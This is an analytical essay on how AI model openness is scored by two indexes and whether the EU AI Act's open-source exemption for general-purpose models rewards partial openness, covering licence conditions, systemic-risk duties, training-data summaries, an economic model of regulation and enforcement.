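Artificial Analysis launched an openness index in December 2025. According to its *Openness Index Methodology*, a model can earn up to 18 points, which the company converts to a scale from 0 to 100. Six points are for availability, split between access to the weights and the terms of their licence. Training data and methods are also worth six points each, half of which depend on licence terms. The company grades the data from base training and from later tuning separately, then averages the results.

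OLMo led at launch with 89, or 16 of the 18 points. It got full marks for sharing its data and methods but lost two points because its data licences require users to credit the source. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67, helped by its extensive technical reports and released training datasets. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis had 14 versions of OLMo, Molmo, Apertus and K2 tied at 89, followed by NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 83. The lowest score was 6, for closed models such as OpenAI's o3.

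The two indexes agree about the extremes. OLMo and Apertus do very well in both, and Artificial Analysis also found that many developers release weights but few release data or methods. It named OpenAI's gpt-oss as a prominent example of open weights with "minimal disclosure otherwise". Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* found a similar gap at Meta, which said that Llama 4's training data included public Instagram and Facebook posts but did not name the public datasets it used.

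The choice of criteria changes the results lower in the rankings. If a developer released a model's base and tuned weights under an unrestricted licence and disclosed nothing else, Artificial Analysis would give the model 6 of 18 points, a score of 33. Under the 12 criteria that the Index now lists, it would get 2.5 points, or 21% of the maximum, because its licence covers only part of the system. Its Artificial Analysis score would therefore be about 1.6 times as high as its Index score.

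LLM360's K2 also ranks higher with Artificial Analysis, where it ties for first, than in the Index, where it is 13th. One likely reason is that the Index grades peer-reviewed papers, model cards and data sheets separately, and Artificial Analysis does not. The gap for NVIDIA is harder to interpret. The Index ranks Llama Nemotron 38th, but that model builds on Meta's Llama 3.3 and is not one of the Nemotron models with published scores of 67 and 83.

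The two groups also describe DeepSeek-R1 differently. Artificial Analysis praised the release as transparent and said it sped up progress because DeepSeek shared how it had made the model. Blankvoort and Dingemanse acknowledged that DeepSeek's reports were more detailed than those of several competitors, but put more weight on the missing data and code. Other developers can learn a new training technique from a good report, but an auditor looking for copyrighted texts needs the data.

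Mozilla's 2026 review found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the OSI's definition requires. This is consistent with the Index's findings about where openness most often fails. The review is much narrower than the Index, since it tests prominent releases against a single requirement. The Index also includes less prominent models such as YuLan-Mini, whose makers published their base model's training data, as Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's team reported in May 2025.

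## Whether the EU AI Act rewards partial openness

The Index's grades have no legal force, but the EU's AI Act gives developers lighter duties if their models count as open source. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that this makes open-washing pay. Their argument has four steps:

1. Open-source status frees a developer from costly duties.
2. A developer can get that status with a suitable licence and a few released parts.
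3. Developers will release the least that qualifies.
4. The Act therefore rewards partial openness.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse quoted a draft of 24 February 2024, which the EU renumbered before adopting the Act.

| Subject | February 2024 draft | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Article 52c(1)(a) | Article 53(1)(a) |
| Minimum contents of that documentation | Annex IXa | Annex XI |
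| Public summary of training content | Article 52c(1)(d) | Article 53(1)(d) |
| Why open-source models deserve favourable treatment | Recital 60i | Recital 102 |
| Limits of the exemption | Recital 60f | Recital 104 |

### The duties that open-source status lifts

The exemption matters mainly for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

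Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets four main duties for providers, the companies or bodies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. They must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, which the authorities can request. They must give information about the model to companies that want to build it into their own products. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

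Open-source status lifts only the first two. It also frees providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there, under Article 54(6).

The exemption waives documents that the public would never have seen. The technical file would go to the authorities, who must keep it confidential, and the other information would go to companies that build on the model. Those companies still get some of that information, because an exempt developer must publish the model's capabilities and limitations. The authorities do without a ready-made file, but they can still question the developer, who must cooperate.

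Every provider must supply a summary of its model's training content. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had described this as a vaguer requirement that open-source developers would face "instead" of technical documentation. According to *Recital 104* of the Act, the requirement still applies to open-source models because releasing a model under an open-source licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data. This is close to Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's complaint. inno3, a French open-source consultancy, calls the Act's exclusion of open-source AI "largely formal" because the copyright and summary duties remain.

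The 2024 paper also listed conformity assessments and human oversight among the burdens on general-purpose AI providers. In the adopted Act, these are duties for high-risk AI systems, meaning finished products in sensitive uses, and they apply even to open-source systems. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes a separate exemption in Article 2(12). As originally adopted, that article excludes open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions, or are subject to Article 50, which sets transparency rules for products such as chatbots.

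The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus but did not change Article 53. The law firm DLA Piper says the rules for general-purpose models remain in place.

The exemption is therefore worth less than Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared. It saves paperwork and, for foreign developers, the cost of a representative, but it does not let anyone keep their training data entirely secret. They did not estimate how much the paperwork costs. The saving probably matters more to a small team than to Meta or Google.

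### What a developer must release to qualify

A developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights, information about its architecture and information about its use. The Act does not require training code, datasets or a scientific paper. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license* reproduces the justification that models released this way "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness", a claim Liesenfeld and Dingemanse would dispute.

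A minimal release would score roughly 3.5 out of 14 under the Index's criteria, with full marks for both sets of weights and half marks for architecture, the model card and the licence.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) make the licence test fairly strict. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences set such a limit at 700 million monthly users, so Llama models should not qualify.

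Responsible AI Licences, such as the one on BloomZ's weights, are a harder case. The European Commission (2025) allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as they do not unfairly target particular users. But it also describes a qualifying licence as one with no restrictions on use except requirements to credit the developer and share under similar terms. Whether BloomZ's licence qualifies could depend on which passage carries more weight.

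The developer also cannot make money from access to the model. Recital 103 of the Act excludes AI components that a provider monetises, including through technical support or a software platform. The European Commission's guidelines are more permissive and allow optional paid support and premium versions with advanced features, provided the free version remains fully usable. A company can therefore publish the weights of one model, sell a better version, and still claim the exemption for the free one.

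This supports Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's claim that a few parts are enough, but not their fear that an approved licence on the weights would be enough by itself, because a developer who explained nothing about the architecture or use would fail. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, which it may revise if the EU's Court of Justice reads the Act differently.

### When a model poses systemic risk

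The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below this figure if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Providers of these models must meet all the ordinary obligations, whatever licence the models carry. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattacks. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends.

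A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it cannot rely on safeguards it has added. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so the developer of an open model well behind the leading closed ones may have a reasonable argument even if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If the Commission accepted the argument, the model could qualify for the open-source exemption again.

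### Four models under the same rules

The table applies the rules to four kinds of general-purpose model, assuming that each developer supplies its model commercially in the EU and that only the last model has systemic risk. A non-profit such as Ai2 might dispute the first assumption. The small model's developer has published the required notes on architecture and use, but nothing about how it trained the model.

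| Model | Documents for authorities and downstream companies | EU representative, for foreign developers | Copyright policy and training-content summary | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small weights-only model, Apache 2.0 | Exempt | Exempt | Required | None |
| Fully documented model, such as OLMo | Exempt | Exempt | Required | None |
| Model under a restrictive licence, such as Llama's | Required | Required | Required | None |
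| Apache 2.0 model with systemic risk | Required | Required | Required | Required |

The Act gives the small weights-only model and OLMo the same relief, so Ai2 gets nothing extra for releasing OLMo's training data and code. This equal treatment is the best evidence for Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's argument, and it remains despite every change between the draft and the adopted text.

However, the same duties affect the two developers differently. Ai2 can summarise data it has already published, while the other developer has to reveal information it has kept secret. The summary requirement therefore reduces the advantage of secrecy, even though the exemption applies whether or not a developer publishes its data.

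Llama, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's main example of open-washing, does not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. Meta may still gain publicity from calling Llama open source, but it would have to change the licence to gain legally. A company that releases a model under an unrestricted licence but withholds the training data can legally take the exemption, provided it meets the other conditions and publishes the required summary of the data. The problem in that case is the conditions the EU set for the exemption.

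### Whether developers will stop at the minimum

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse assume that developers will do no more than the law requires. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, worked out when a profit-seeking developer would behave this way.

In their model, a developer and a specialist first agree how to split the revenue from a general-purpose model. The developer then chooses how open to make it, from 0 for fully closed to 1 for fully open, and the specialist adapts it to a particular task. A regulator has already set a threshold for counting as open source. A developer who falls below it pays a penalty, which represents the cost of the duties that open-source models escape. The developer's payoff is:

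(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p, where p applies only if ω < θ

Here ω is the openness the developer chooses, θ is the threshold and p is the penalty. The model's performance is α₀ before the specialist adapts it and α₁ afterwards. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, its reputational gain from an open one is ε, and the cost of running the model is c. Openness therefore improves the developer's reputation and saves hosting costs, but it reduces the developer's revenue and adds the cost of documenting and releasing the model safely.

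Comparing a fully closed model with one exactly at the threshold, and holding α₁ fixed, the developer prefers to open up when:

p > θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, c is 0.05 and performance stays at 1. The right-hand side is then 1.35θ. If the threshold θ is 0.2, any penalty above 0.27 makes the developer open the model to exactly 0.2. If the threshold is 0.8, the penalty would have to exceed 1.08, but the developer earns only 0.45 from a closed model before any penalty, so it would leave the market. With a penalty of 0.3, the developer would meet the 0.2 threshold but keep the model closed if the threshold were 0.8.

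Qiu and colleagues find this pattern more generally. A developer who responds to the rule chooses exactly the level of openness the threshold requires, and a threshold that is too high relative to the penalty produces no extra openness. For weaker models, a well-chosen rule can benefit both the developer and the specialist, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase their joint revenue. For stronger models, the rule can at most shift gains from the developer to the specialist.

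This result supports Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's prediction, but only under assumptions that nearly guarantee it. In the formal model, the regulator gives no reward for openness above the threshold, so a developer goes further only if reputation or lower hosting costs make it worthwhile. Ai2 and the makers of Apertus go much further, presumably because research and public access are among their aims. The model also reduces openness to one number, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warn against, and Qiu and colleagues did not estimate the model's values from developers' actual costs.

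Under the actual Act, a developer that fails to qualify for the open-source exemption loses little, mostly facing more paperwork. The exemption gives developers of models with systemic risk no reason to release anything, because their duties are the same at every level of openness. Meta was already releasing Llama weights without the training data in 2023, two years before the duties began, so the Act may reinforce this practice but cannot have started it.

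### Training-content summaries and enforcement

Much now depends on how informative the summaries are. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that companies would lobby hard over the template, because the law left "sufficiently detailed" undefined. They also cited the open-policy advocate Alek Tarkowski, who warned that the draft set no meaningful standard for dataset transparency.

The Commission issued the template in July 2025. New models have needed a summary since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Those developers may also leave gaps where information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must disclose and justify each one. This exception is reasonable for an old research model whose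 team has dispersed, but it could also help a company that never kept good records.

Companies that fine-tune someone else's model often do not have to publish a training-data summary. The Commission generally treats them as providers only if their tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, which few currently do. Even then, the summary covers only the data they added. These rules apply whether or not the model is open source. Many of the models in Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's surveys are tuned versions of Llama or Mistral models, so much of the instruction-tuning data that the two researchers want to see could remain undisclosed.

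The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes supervision before these requests as very cooperative.

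Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many of the requests concerned copyright. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on a small Spanish technology site, reported more than thirty recipients and said the copyright requests were aimed particularly at companies that had not published summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks. If so, some providers still had no summary a year after the duty began. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether any had claimed the open-source exemption. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

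### A broad exemption or a graded one

The EU's main argument for a broad exemption is that open models help research, innovation and economic growth. People can get much of this benefit from weights alone, as the users of r/LocalLLaMA do. A broad exemption also spares universities and small companies from preparing files that the public would never read. A stricter test could deny the exemption to some of them if they train models on private data. If Qiu and colleagues are right, a high threshold with a small reward would persuade few commercial developers to release more.

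These are good reasons to exempt small developers, but they are weaker reasons to give a large company that hides its data the same treatment as a non-profit that publishes everything. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse want regulators to "incentivise and regulate data disclosure". They propose using their 14 dimensions to decide what a summary should contain and which forms of openness should count. They accept that regulators may want a cutoff, but do not say where it should be.

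A legal cutoff would need much more reliable grading than the Index now provides, because half a point could decide whether a company has a duty. A minimum grade for data would work better than a total score, since developers could not make up for keeping data secret by adding documentation. This minimum would distinguish OLMo from the weights-only model in the table.

Copyright is a more serious obstacle. A developer may be allowed to copy a text for training but not to publish it, so a rule requiring release of the full dataset could force the developer to break the law. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that disclosure also exposes developers to lawsuits. An exemption from some paperwork is unlikely to persuade a company to take that risk.

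Yet secrecy makes it hard for copyright holders to use their rights. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice on a claim by the Hungarian firm Like Company over Google's use of its news articles in the Gemini chatbot. He thought that training a language model involves copying protected works. But he considered the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. Publishers will often struggle to provide this evidence unless developers disclose their sources.

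Developers could name their datasets and main sources without republishing the texts, and let auditors inspect sensitive material in private. Regulators could demand this through the training-content summary, which is already required for both open and closed models. This would serve Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's aim better than a graded exemption, because a company could not avoid disclosure by giving up the open-source label.
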